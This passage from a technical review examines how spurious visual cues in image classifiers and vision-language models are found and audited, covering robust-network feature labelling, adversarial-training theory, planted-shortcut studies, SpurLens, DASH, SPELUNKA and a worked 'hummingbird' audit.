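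In other work, models name the neurons. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether vision-language models give better names when they see contrasting examples as well as the photographs that activate a neuron. This resembles Wang and colleagues' use of photographs that produce weak responses. The tests include the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of a ResNet-50 before the class scores. Another network scores the names, and even a good name doesn't establish whether the thing it describes is part of the object.

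*DifFRACT* (2026) compares a vision-language model with people more directly, though on pictures made by image generators with altered internal features. The model received the same instructions and pictures as the human annotators. In four of five experiments, it agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

In the remaining experiment, the alterations removed what makes a baseball bat recognisable but kept its general shape and the scene around it. The annotators no longer recognised 114 of the stick-like objects as bats. The vision-language model called 53 of these a clear bat, probably because a bat would fit the scene. Llama 3.2 made the same kind of mistake when it reported fire hydrants in streets without one. A model with this weakness could label a neuron that responds to a baseball field "core" because it wrongly detects part of a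 bat there.

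## Whether one robust model can stand in for other models

Salient ImageNet and the spuriosity rankings get their cues from a single robust ResNet-50. These cues are useful for checking other classifiers only if those classifiers rely on them too.

### The argument from the data

Wang and colleagues argue that the photographs, not the network, determine which patterns predict a class, so nearly all models will learn the most predictive ones. They accept that their robust model misses some patterns other models use, but they think these are mainly adversarial patterns that mean nothing to people and that a search for understandable cues should ignore.

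Their evidence includes the 0.69 correlation between different models' spurious gaps. Zero-shot CLIP models have the lowest correlations with the others, as you'd expect if the training data matter most, because CLIP learned from different images. Wang and colleagues also report that CLIP loses much of its unusual robustness to missing cues when its image network stays fixed and only a new final layer is trained on ImageNet. So a model seems to start depending on ImageNet's cues once it learns ImageNet's labels, even if its features stay the same.

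This supports the argument, but a robust model trained on ImageNet is a doubtful stand-in for a model trained on other data. The training method matters too, since Kang and colleagues found large differences between transformers that had the same architecture but were trained with different methods.

### Removing colour, texture or shape

Wang and colleagues also tested whether two networks use the same information within each cue. They turned the labelled regions grey to remove colour, or blurred them to remove fine texture. They also tried cutting the regions into patches and rotating each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, which disrupts the shape by breaking up long edges.

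They did this for all 5,000 class-neuron pairs, using the 65 photographs that most activated each neuron, and measured how accuracy changed. For spurious features, they first excluded any part of the region that overlapped a core mask. Some results are intuitive. For example, colour matters a lot for the body of a European green lizard. In one photograph of a bookcase, rotating patches of the books changed the prediction to "tobacco shop".

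The accuracy changes of a ResNet-50 and DeiT-Small, the small vision transformer from the Hard ImageNet tests, had a correlation of 0.724 (like the 0.69, this is labeled $r^2$ in an appendix). The two networks differed most when the patches were rotated. The ResNet often lost accuracy while the transformer lost almost none, probably because vision transformers tolerate rearranged patches unusually well.

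The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The robust model supplied all the regions, so the test can't detect cues that the other two networks use outside those regions. Altering a large region probably also hurts both networks more than altering a small one, whether or not they use the cue, and this alone would produce some correlation. Altering random regions of the same sizes would show how much of the correlation comes from region size. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If DeiT-Small always lost half as much accuracy as the ResNet, the correlation would still be 1.

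### Why an adversary can make spurious cues attractive

A more direct challenge is that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features, as *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows.

They begin with a linear model. The quantity to predict, $Y$, is a weighted sum of some core inputs plus a little noise. The spurious inputs are correlated with the core ones but add no information once you know them. An adversary can change the inputs $X$ by an amount $\delta$, so the loss for a model with weights $\theta$ is

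$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}\big(Y - \langle X+\delta,\, \theta\rangle\big)^2\right]$$

The budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change, and the norm $p$ determines how that size is measured. An $\ell_1$ budget caps the sum of the absolute changes to all the input values, an $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each input value separately. The robust ResNet-50 was trained with an $\ell_2$ budget.

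For normally distributed inputs, they prove that this loss has a simple form, which expands to

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c_1\,\sigma_\theta\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_q + \epsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error without an adversary, and $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, is the furthest the adversary can push the prediction. The norm $\|\theta\|_q$ is the largest absolute weight for an $\ell_1$ adversary, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an $\ell_2$ adversary, and the sum of the absolute weights for an $\ell_\infty$ adversary.

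An invented example has one core input and one spurious input, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.9. $Y$ is the core input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One model has a weight of 1 on the core input and 0 on the spurious input, while another has a weight of 0.5 on each. The adversary has a budget of 0.5.

| Adversary | Loss, core input only | Loss, weight shared |
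|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| $\ell_1$ | 0.340 | 0.220 |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.340 | 0.323 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| $\ell_\infty$, spurious input three times as large | 0.340 | 0.301 |

Without an adversary, sharing the weight between the core and spurious inputs is worse than using the core input alone, because the spurious input is an imperfect substitute. Sharing is better with an $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ adversary, which can change the core-only prediction by 0.5 but the prediction with shared weight by only 0.25 under $\ell_1$ and 0.35 under $\ell_2$.

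An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change both inputs by the full 0.5 at once, so sharing gives no protection and only adds error. The last row shows the exception, where the spurious input has a standard deviation of 3. It then needs a weight of only 0.167 to have the same influence, so a change of 0.5 has little effect.

Moayeri and colleagues ran simulations with two core and three spurious inputs and measured what share of the squared weights fell on the spurious ones. This share rose with the adversary's budget for both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ adversaries. For a strong $\ell_1$ adversary, it levels off at $(m-c)/m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $c$ the number of core inputs, because the best model then gives every input about the same weight. That limit is 60% here. When the researchers disrupted the correlation between core and spurious inputs, performance fell more for models that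 used all the inputs than for models that could use only the core ones.

The theory is consistent with Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, in which adversarial training makes a model drop inputs that a small change can reverse. A lake is too large for a small change to remove, so adversarial training shouldn't make the model drop it and may make the model rely on it more. But photographs don't divide neatly into core and spurious inputs, and the theorem doesn't account for the effects of limited training data, so the prediction needs testing on real networks.

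### Twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 robust networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five $\ell_2$ and five $\ell_\infty$ training budgets. One of them is a ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, the kind used for the rankings. It labels 62.83% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard ResNet-50.

Two of their tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes. The background gap on this dataset is a model's accuracy when the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, minus its accuracy when the background is random. For Waterbirds, they trained a new final layer for each network and compared its accuracy on birds shown against their usual background with its accuracy on birds shown against the other one. The table shows how many robust networks had a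 larger gap than the standard network with the same architecture.

| Test | $\ell_2$ networks | $\ell_\infty$ networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Robust models can depend much more on the background than standard models do. With random backgrounds, the ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 5 loses 18.9% of its accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 loses 9.7%. Five other architectures trained with an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 gave similar results. However, some wider ResNets trained with $\ell_\infty$ budgets seemed to depend less on the background than their standard versions, which the theory doesn't explain.

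Robust networks also did worse than expected from their ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes. They had no such shortfall on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur affect the object and its surroundings equally. But ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background, so the ImageNet-9 result is easier to interpret.

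In a separate experiment, the researchers used ordinary training on small images with a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. A stronger link between tint and class made the networks more accurate, and this benefit was up to four times as large when an adversary attacked them. This matches the theory's prediction that a spurious cue is especially useful against an adversary.

Lower accuracy could explain part of the difference between robust and standard networks. A network that is worse at recognising objects, whatever the cause, may rely more on the background. You could check this by comparing networks of similar accuracy, such as the ResNet-50 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 (70.43%) and the standard ResNet-18 (69.79%). If the robust network still had a much larger background gap, low accuracy couldn't be the reason.

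### A good detector or a misleading one?

Wang and colleagues cite these results in defence of their method. If a robust model relies more on spurious features than on core ones, it may miss some core features, but their method is meant to find the spurious ones. On this view, a cue that a standard model uses only slightly could be easier to find in the robust model.

This is a good argument for using the robust model to list possible spurious cues, but not for using it to measure how much other models depend on them. Suppose that water adds 2 points to the "otter" logit in the robust model and 0.3 points in a standard one (again, invented numbers). Water belongs on the list for both, but perhaps only the robust model would fail to recognise an otter on a lawn. Likewise, about 13% of the labelled neurons are spurious, but that figure comes from one robust network and is weak evidence of how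 much a standard network relies on such cues.

To measure that, you have to test the standard network itself. Spurious ImageNet's photographs were used to test standard models, which were harder to fool. *Spurious Features Everywhere* makes a similarly moderate claim that most cues from its robust model carry over to a wide range of classifiers, but not every classifier learns every cue.

Wang and colleagues also say their own rankings confirm that robust models depend more on spurious cues. They fitted a line that predicts a model's accuracy on low-spuriosity photographs from its accuracy on high-spuriosity ones, and adversarially trained ResNets fell furthest below it. But this test is partly circular, because the cues came from a robust ResNet-50. Other robust ResNets are likely to share its cues, while a standard model might depend just as heavily on cues that aren't in the rankings.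 ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds avoid this problem because their backgrounds don't come from a robust model's neurons.

Core features that the robust model misses can also cause problems. The later version of the noise test treats everything outside the core masks as background. If the robust model doesn't use an animal's tail, the tail may fall outside the mask, and a standard model that legitimately uses it will appear to depend on the background.

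### Cues that the robust model misses

The idea that the robust model misses only meaningless patterns is probably too optimistic, because a small alteration can remove something visible. Imagine a faint watermark of 41 by 41 pixels that raises every colour value by 0.04, or about ten of the 256 brightness steps. The distance between the photograph with and without the watermark is

$$0.04 \times \sqrt{3 \times 41^2} = 2.84,$$

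which is within the training radius of 3. You could probably see this watermark against a plain sky. Yet the adversary in the training can erase it, or add it to photographs of another class, so the robust model learns not to trust it. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage a standard model from using it. Kang and colleagues did find transformers that depend on watermarks, though those may have been bolder than this one.

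Researchers miss other cues because of how they search the robust model. They label five neurons per class, so they can miss a cue that ranks sixth in the robust model but could rank first in another. They can also miss a cue that is spread over many neurons without dominating any of them. This may be why none of the top five neurons in the robust model used for the rankings detects the hummingbird feeder. Neural PCA, which combines many neurons, did find the feeder, but in a different robust model, so the difference between the models could also explain the result.

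### How much the pictures reveal

Even within the robust model, the labels depend on how accurately the pictures show what each neuron detects. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested such pictures on Inception-V1, a standard network, in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). They generated images that maximised the score for a class, such as "cat". If such an image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

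They measured this on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The generated images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, a generated image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. They also showed that someone who can edit a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy.

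The problem is partly mathematical, because maximising a neuron's response finds the single image it responds to most, which reveals little about how it responds to other images. A neuron might respond most strongly to feeders and almost as strongly to red flowers, but the resulting image could show only a feeder. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the images with the highest and lowest responses doesn't guarantee that you can predict even whether the response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

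They identify an exception for functions that change slowly enough, which might seem to help robust models. Suppose a neuron's output can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and its highest and lowest outputs differ by $R$. Then any image within $R/(2L)$ of the image that produces the highest output must produce an output closer to the highest than to the lowest.

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes, but only up to a radius of 3. Two photographs of the usual size that differ by 0.3 in every colour value are about 116 apart. For the guarantee to cover both photographs, the neuron's output would have to change by less than half its range over that distance, which the training does not ensure.

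The pictures may still be more reliable for robust networks than for Inception-V1. Engstrom and colleagues found that the patterns in their generated images also appeared in the photographs that most activated the same neurons. Running the similarity check on the robust ResNet-50 would test this better. Geirhos and colleagues advise using such pictures to explore a network, not to confirm what it does, and always looking at real images too. Salient ImageNet follows the second part of this advice by showing workers photographs and heatmaps alongside the feature attacks.

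### Finding cues in standard models directly

Researchers turned to robust models because the neurons of standard ones rarely match anything a person can name. Sparse autoencoders are another way to address this problem, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies them to vision transformers. The transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers. The autoencoder converts this list into another in which most entries are zero, and learns to reconstruct the original from it. An entry in the new list often responds to one recognisable pattern, and people can look at the patches that activate it most.

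*BlueGlass* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to Grounding DINO, an object detector. One unit responds strongly to hands, and the paper treats this as a spurious correlation. The case resembles "band aid" in ImageNet, where fingers accompany the object. But hands are part of a person, so the correlation is spurious only if the unit helps detect something else, such as a phone.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for ImageNet cues in a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates part of the computation in every layer. Its weights show how strongly each feature feeds into later ones. For a given class, they pick a feature that strongly affects the logit, then count as spurious any earlier features that feed into it strongly but rarely appear with it in photographs of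 the class.

This search finds graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird", the same two cues that neural PCA found in a robust ResNet-50. It's encouraging that they also appear in a network with a different architecture and no adversarial training. But Chen and colleagues show results for only these two classes, both already well-known examples, so you can't tell how often the two methods would agree.

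The rule can also mislabel features. If nearly every plate in the photographs has food on it, the rule would label food a genuine cause of the prediction, because food appears with the class too often to count as spurious. It could also label a real part of the object spurious if that part is rarely visible, such as the underside of a plate. The method sorts the features without human labels, but someone still has to look at the images to see what each feature is and whether the sorting makes sense.

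Working inside the standard model lets you switch features off and measure the effect. For 50 random ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important features with their average values. The transformer's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, compared with 66% when they replaced random features instead.

They also tried to remove CLIP's dependence on the background in Waterbirds. They switched off the features that were important for images with one kind of background but not the other. Accuracy on water birds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on land birds in front of land fell from 98% to 95%. They report only these two groups, so the effect on accuracy for birds in front of water is unknown.

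## Auditing a model for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance

An auditor who finds ten spurious cues in a model also needs to know how many the search missed. The miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{cues the model uses that the search did not find}}{\text{all cues the model uses}}$$

The neuron search found 630 spurious features in ImageNet and neural PCA found 322. There is no complete list of ImageNet's spurious features, so nobody knows what fraction either method found.

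You can get a partial answer by comparing the two searches. Each of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet has a cue that can trigger the class on its own, but the neuron search found no spurious neuron in the top five for 46 of them. This isn't a miss rate for ImageNet as a whole, because the 100 classes weren't a random sample and cues that both searches missed aren't counted. Both searches used the last layer of a robust ResNet-50, so they probably miss some of the same cues.

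You can plant the shortcuts yourself so that you know how many there are to find. You add a mark to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that it relies on the mark, and see whether someone who doesn't know about the mark can find it.

### A hospital tag, two stripes and a blurred background

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three spurious signals: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Each signal appeared with only one class, such as "pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays.

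To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for an image without the signal, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. A score of 0.9 means adding the tag turns 90% of the other predictions into "pre-puberty". A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

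The study then tested three kinds of explanation. It included four feature attribution methods, which mark the pixels that most affect a class score. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept, such as "wrist", that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's loss on a test image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of attribution maps with a measure of visual similarity. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four methods.

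| Maps compared | Hand X-rays, tag | Dogs, tag | Hand X-rays, blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on a marked image, and an ideal map of the mark alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.88 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Normal model on a marked image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.73–0.81 | not reported |
| Spurious and normal models, both on unmarked images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.24–0.64 |

The first row shows that attributions highlight a visible tag if the auditor looks at a tagged image, but they fail for the blur even on blurred images. The second row is more worrying, because the maps also highlight the tag for the normal model, which ignores it. For the dogs, the simplest method scores 0.76 on the normal model and 0.71 on the spurious one. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it.

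The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the signal and has only unmarked images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this person. But for the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by their guide, so the maps do differ. The table doesn't show whether maps from two normal models trained separately would differ as much. Even if they wouldn't, an auditor usually has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

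*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score that works for every kind of explanation. It also compares models with and without the shortcut, so it has the same practical difficulty.

When Adebayo and colleagues supplied examples of the shortcuts, TCAV detected the tag and stripes but not the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, the results for spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions retrieved tagged training images, but only if the test image had a tag. They also tried a version of TCAV that cuts images into segments and uses the segments as concepts, so nobody has to think of concepts in advance. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and didn't work for the stripes or blur.

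### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for deployment. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One of two groups received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
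|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (an attribution method) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3 and left the normal model's at 4, so these explanations seem to have made people slightly more hesitant, but not enough to stop a deployment.

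### Would a robust model have revealed the tag?

Adebayo and colleagues tested only models without adversarial training. They cite evidence that the gradients of adversarially trained models better show which features matter, so applying their results to the robust-feature methods is an inference.

For the tag, the argument favours robust features. The explanations failed mainly because the auditor didn't know to look at a tagged image. If a neuron responded to the tag, the five photographs that Salient ImageNet shows for it would probably all have tags, so the auditor could notice the tag without suspecting it beforehand. Adversarial training wouldn't remove the model's feature for a bold tag, because a white label of 20 by 30 pixels on the black part of a greyscale X-ray changes the image by $\sqrt{600} \approx 24$, far more than the usual training radius of 3.

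The blur would be harder to find, because five dogs in front of blurred backgrounds look like ordinary portraits, and a heatmap on the background doesn't show that the blur matters. A worker might correctly answer "background" without knowing that the cue was the blur.

Waterbirds is a limited test because its creators chose the link between bird and background. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Moayeri and colleagues found neurons that focus entirely on the background in Waterbirds images, but this was a single cue that they already knew about.

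A better test would plant 30 different cues in 30 ImageNet classes and confirm with the spurious score that a standard model relies on each one. People who didn't know the cues would then label the robust model's features. If they found 24 of the 30, the miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%. Natural cues vary more than planted ones and are probably harder to find, so the miss rate for natural cues could be higher.

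### SpurLens: cues from a language model

SpurLens ranks photographs by cues that GPT-4 suggests and an object detector finds. Hosseini and colleagues say it aims for precision rather than completeness. It therefore doesn't provide a miss rate either.

The researchers tested five models on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. For each cue, they took the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked photographs and asked the models, in three wordings, whether the object was present. To measure false reports, they ranked 5,000 random photographs from outside the class.

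| Model | Object recognised, cue strong | Object recognised, cue absent | Falsely reported, cue strong | Falsely reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4% | 91.7% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0% | 83.3% | 18.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 90.6% | 72.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 93.0% | 77.3% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 83.8% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

False reports are at least 18 times as common when the cue is present for four models. For Qwen3.5, the newest, they are about 10 times as common, so the paper's figure of at least 18 does not hold for every model. All these figures are for the worst cue found in each class, not a typical one.

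Hosseini and colleagues also removed the image patches that contained the object. In Hard ImageNet photographs altered this way, Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 50.2% of those with strong cues and 37.2% of those with weak cues, compared with 6.6% of completely black images. The shape of the missing patches may have revealed the object, but that doesn't explain why Qwen2-VL reported it more often when the cues were strong.

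Changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When Qwen2-VL had to describe the picture before answering, its rate of false reports in photographs with the cue fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, but the share of objects it recognised without their cue also fell, from 91.9% to 82.3%. Telling models to ignore misleading backgrounds increased false reports in all three models tested, and almost doubled them for LLaVA, from 12.5% to 24.6%.

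### DASH: searching billions of photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for photographs that make a multimodal model report an absent object. The search works like this:

1. Llama 3.1-70B, a language model, writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might mislead a model about the object, without mentioning the object itself.
2. One version of DASH uses these descriptions as search queries. The other generates an image from each description and adjusts it until it misleads the model.
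3. For each query, DASH retrieves 20 similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those where the model reports the object but an object detector doesn't.
4. It retrieves 50 similar photographs for each one it kept, to see whether the error is systematic.
5. It groups the photographs that mislead the model into clusters.

The adjustment in step 2 minimises

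$$-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{yes} \mid q(C)\big) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big),$$

where $q(C)$ is the image that the generator produces from input $C$. The first term rewards a "yes" from the model under test. The second penalises images in which the detector finds the object, since otherwise the generator could simply draw it.

Like neural PCA, DASH creates a picture that triggers a prediction, then finds real photographs that trigger the same prediction. It uses an image generator instead of a robust model, because the generator keeps the pictures realistic without adversarial training. It also uses the detector instead of people to check that the object is absent. DASH groups the photographs into clusters but doesn't name the cue, so someone still has to work out what the photographs in a cluster have in common.

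Augustin and colleagues searched for 380 objects with three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT. They found about 950,000 images in 19,281 clusters. When people checked ten photographs per object for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

The two versions of DASH also show some of what a language model fails to suggest. For "dam", the written descriptions led to four clusters, all of waterfalls and other water scenes, while the adjusted images led to ten, including cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. For "leopard", the adjusted images also led to photographs of beads. SpurLens relies entirely on a language model's suggestions, so it would probably miss cues like these. But DASH doesn't find every cue either, and Augustin and colleagues say that exhaustive coverage isn't possible.

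Many of the photographs also mislead other models. On average, they fooled the largest version of Qwen2-VL 18% of the time and Llama 3.2 11% of the time. Replacing only the language model in LLaVA-NeXT lowered the rate from 49% to 26% for one set of photographs. In another model, replacing only the vision encoder, the part that processes the image, lowered the average rate from 60% to 43%. Models that were harder to fool also tended to recognise fewer objects that were really there, so some of the difference comes from how readily a model answers "yes".

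This helps with a disagreement about where the errors come from. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a vision encoder's output and found a spurious gap of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's, so they conclude that the encoder is already biased. *NoLan* (2026) found that the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 can usually detect whether an object is present even when the full model gets it wrong, and attributes the errors to the language model's priors. Both findings can be true, since an encoder can be right most of the time and still be less accurate when the usual cue is missing.

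Augustin and colleagues built a test set from photographs in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 had reported an object that two people confirmed was absent. The set contains 1,341 photographs for 70 objects. Asked whether the object was present, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of them, and three other models that weren't used to select the photographs did so for 41% to 60%. Because the photographs were chosen for having misled two models, these results don't show how often models make this mistake in ordinary use.

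Training PaliGemma on DASH's photographs raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 68.0% on the test set, where half the photographs show the objects. Its average score for answering other questions about images fell from 70.4% to 69.5%. Later work, such as *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), explores ways to make a model forget a learned association.

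### SPELUNKA: counting what a model ranks highly

SpurLens and DASH both need questions with a right answer. An image search for "good person" has no right answer, so you can't measure its errors. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the images a model ranks highest for a query with all the images in the collection. One model captions each image and another extracts the things the captions mention, such as "smiling" or "tie". If 30% of all captions mention smiling but 45% of those for the top-ranked images do, the ranking model seems to associate the query with smiling.

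The captions will contain mistakes. Suppose that the captioner mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the images that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't. Then the expected difference in the captions is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

so as long as the captioner does better than chance, its mistakes shrink the difference but don't reverse it.

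This proof assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on the top-ranked images and on the rest, which may not hold. Suppose that 30% of the people in each group are smiling and $\beta$ is 5%, but the top-ranked faces are clearer, so $\alpha$ is 80% there and 60% overall. The captions would mention smiling in 27.5% of the top-ranked images and 21.5% overall. This 6-point difference exceeds the 5 points that Parent and colleagues normally require, even though smiling is equally common in both groups.

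They also require a statistically reliable difference, and they checked some results on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 associations they could compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections. For example, a model called AIMv2 ranked Asian women higher for the query "person" in both. They report that SPELUNKA recovered two artificial shortcuts, the backgrounds in Waterbirds and a planted greyscale effect. Recovering known shortcuts is the right kind of test, but two are too few to estimate how often the method misses one. The method also can't find anything the captions don't mention.

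### A worked audit of "hummingbird"

An audit can support three claims about a cue: that it is present in the data, that the model is sensitive to it, and that it alone determines the prediction. Each claim needs its own evidence, as in the example of the hummingbird and its feeder.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* reports that about 15% of the training photographs clearly show a feeder. You could count feeders without running a model, so this figure shows only that the candidate cue is present in the data, not whether a model relies on it.

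Using several searches helps, since each can find cues that another misses. Neural PCA revealed the feeder when the top five neurons didn't. SpurLens also ranked "feeder" as the strongest cue for "bird" in LLaVA, without using a robust model or ImageNet's hummingbird labels.

Two people should independently label each candidate cue as part of the bird or not, because labelling errors would affect every later step. Red flowers need a separate entry from feeders, since the neural PCA component for feeders also responds to them.

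The auditor needs four sets of photographs, showing hummingbirds with feeders, hummingbirds without feeders, feeders without hummingbirds, and similar gardens with neither. They find the photographs by text search and check them by eye, without using the model under audit, because choosing photographs that already fool the model would exaggerate the error rate.

**Measure both errors.** Suppose that you have 200 photographs in each set and get these results, which are invented:

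| Photographs | Labelled "hummingbird" | After SpuFix | After SpuFix and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird and feeder | 96% | 93% | 92% |
| Hummingbird, no feeder | 84% | 83% | 89% |
| Feeder, no hummingbird | 58% | 20% | 12% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Before any repair, the model misses 4% of the hummingbirds with a feeder and 16% of those without. The 12-point difference has a standard error of about 3, so it's unlikely to be chance. It suggests that the model is sensitive to the feeder, but the birds without feeders may be smaller or in flight, which could also explain the difference. An auditor can test this by editing the feeder out of the photographs that have one, leaving the birds unchanged, and counting how many predictions change. Replacing a similar patch of background elsewhere in each photograph would show whether the editing itself causes errors.

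The 58% in the third row is evidence that the feeder can cause the model to predict "hummingbird" without the bird. The garden is probably not responsible, since the figure for similar gardens is 1%. But some of the photographs may also contain red flowers, so it is worth editing out the feeder here as well. If the model then stops predicting "hummingbird", the feeder was causing the prediction in that scene.

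The published evidence for this claim includes strong individual examples but is weak on how often the error occurs. The robust ResNet-50 labelled 6 of 10 feeder photographs "hummingbird" when the photographs were chosen without a model's help, which is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. It also helps to record the classifier's confidence, because ImageNet has no class for feeders and any label would be wrong. A multimodal model can answer "no" when asked about a hummingbird, so a "yes" is clearer evidence of an error.

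Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. If the third row were 1% and the 12-point difference remained after editing, the model would be sensitive to the feeder, but the feeder alone wouldn't decide the prediction. If the difference also disappeared, the feeder would be common in the training data but have no measurable effect on this model's predictions, so the model wouldn't need repair.

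SpuFix can reduce the model's false alarms, but it can't recover the hummingbirds the model misses. For those, you could retrain the last layer on images of hummingbirds without feeders.

After the repair, the auditor measures the model again on photographs that played no part in the search or the repair. In the invented results, false alarms fall from 58% to 12%. The share of birds missed falls from 16% to 11% in photographs without feeders but rises from 4% to 8% in photographs with them. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of photograph will occur in use.

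The auditor should also repeat the search for cues, because the repaired model may rely more on red flowers. Before the search, the auditor can plant a few artificial cues in other classes of a test copy of the model and ask someone who doesn't know about them to look for cues. If that person misses most of the planted cues, finding no other cue for "hummingbird" is only weak evidence that none exists.
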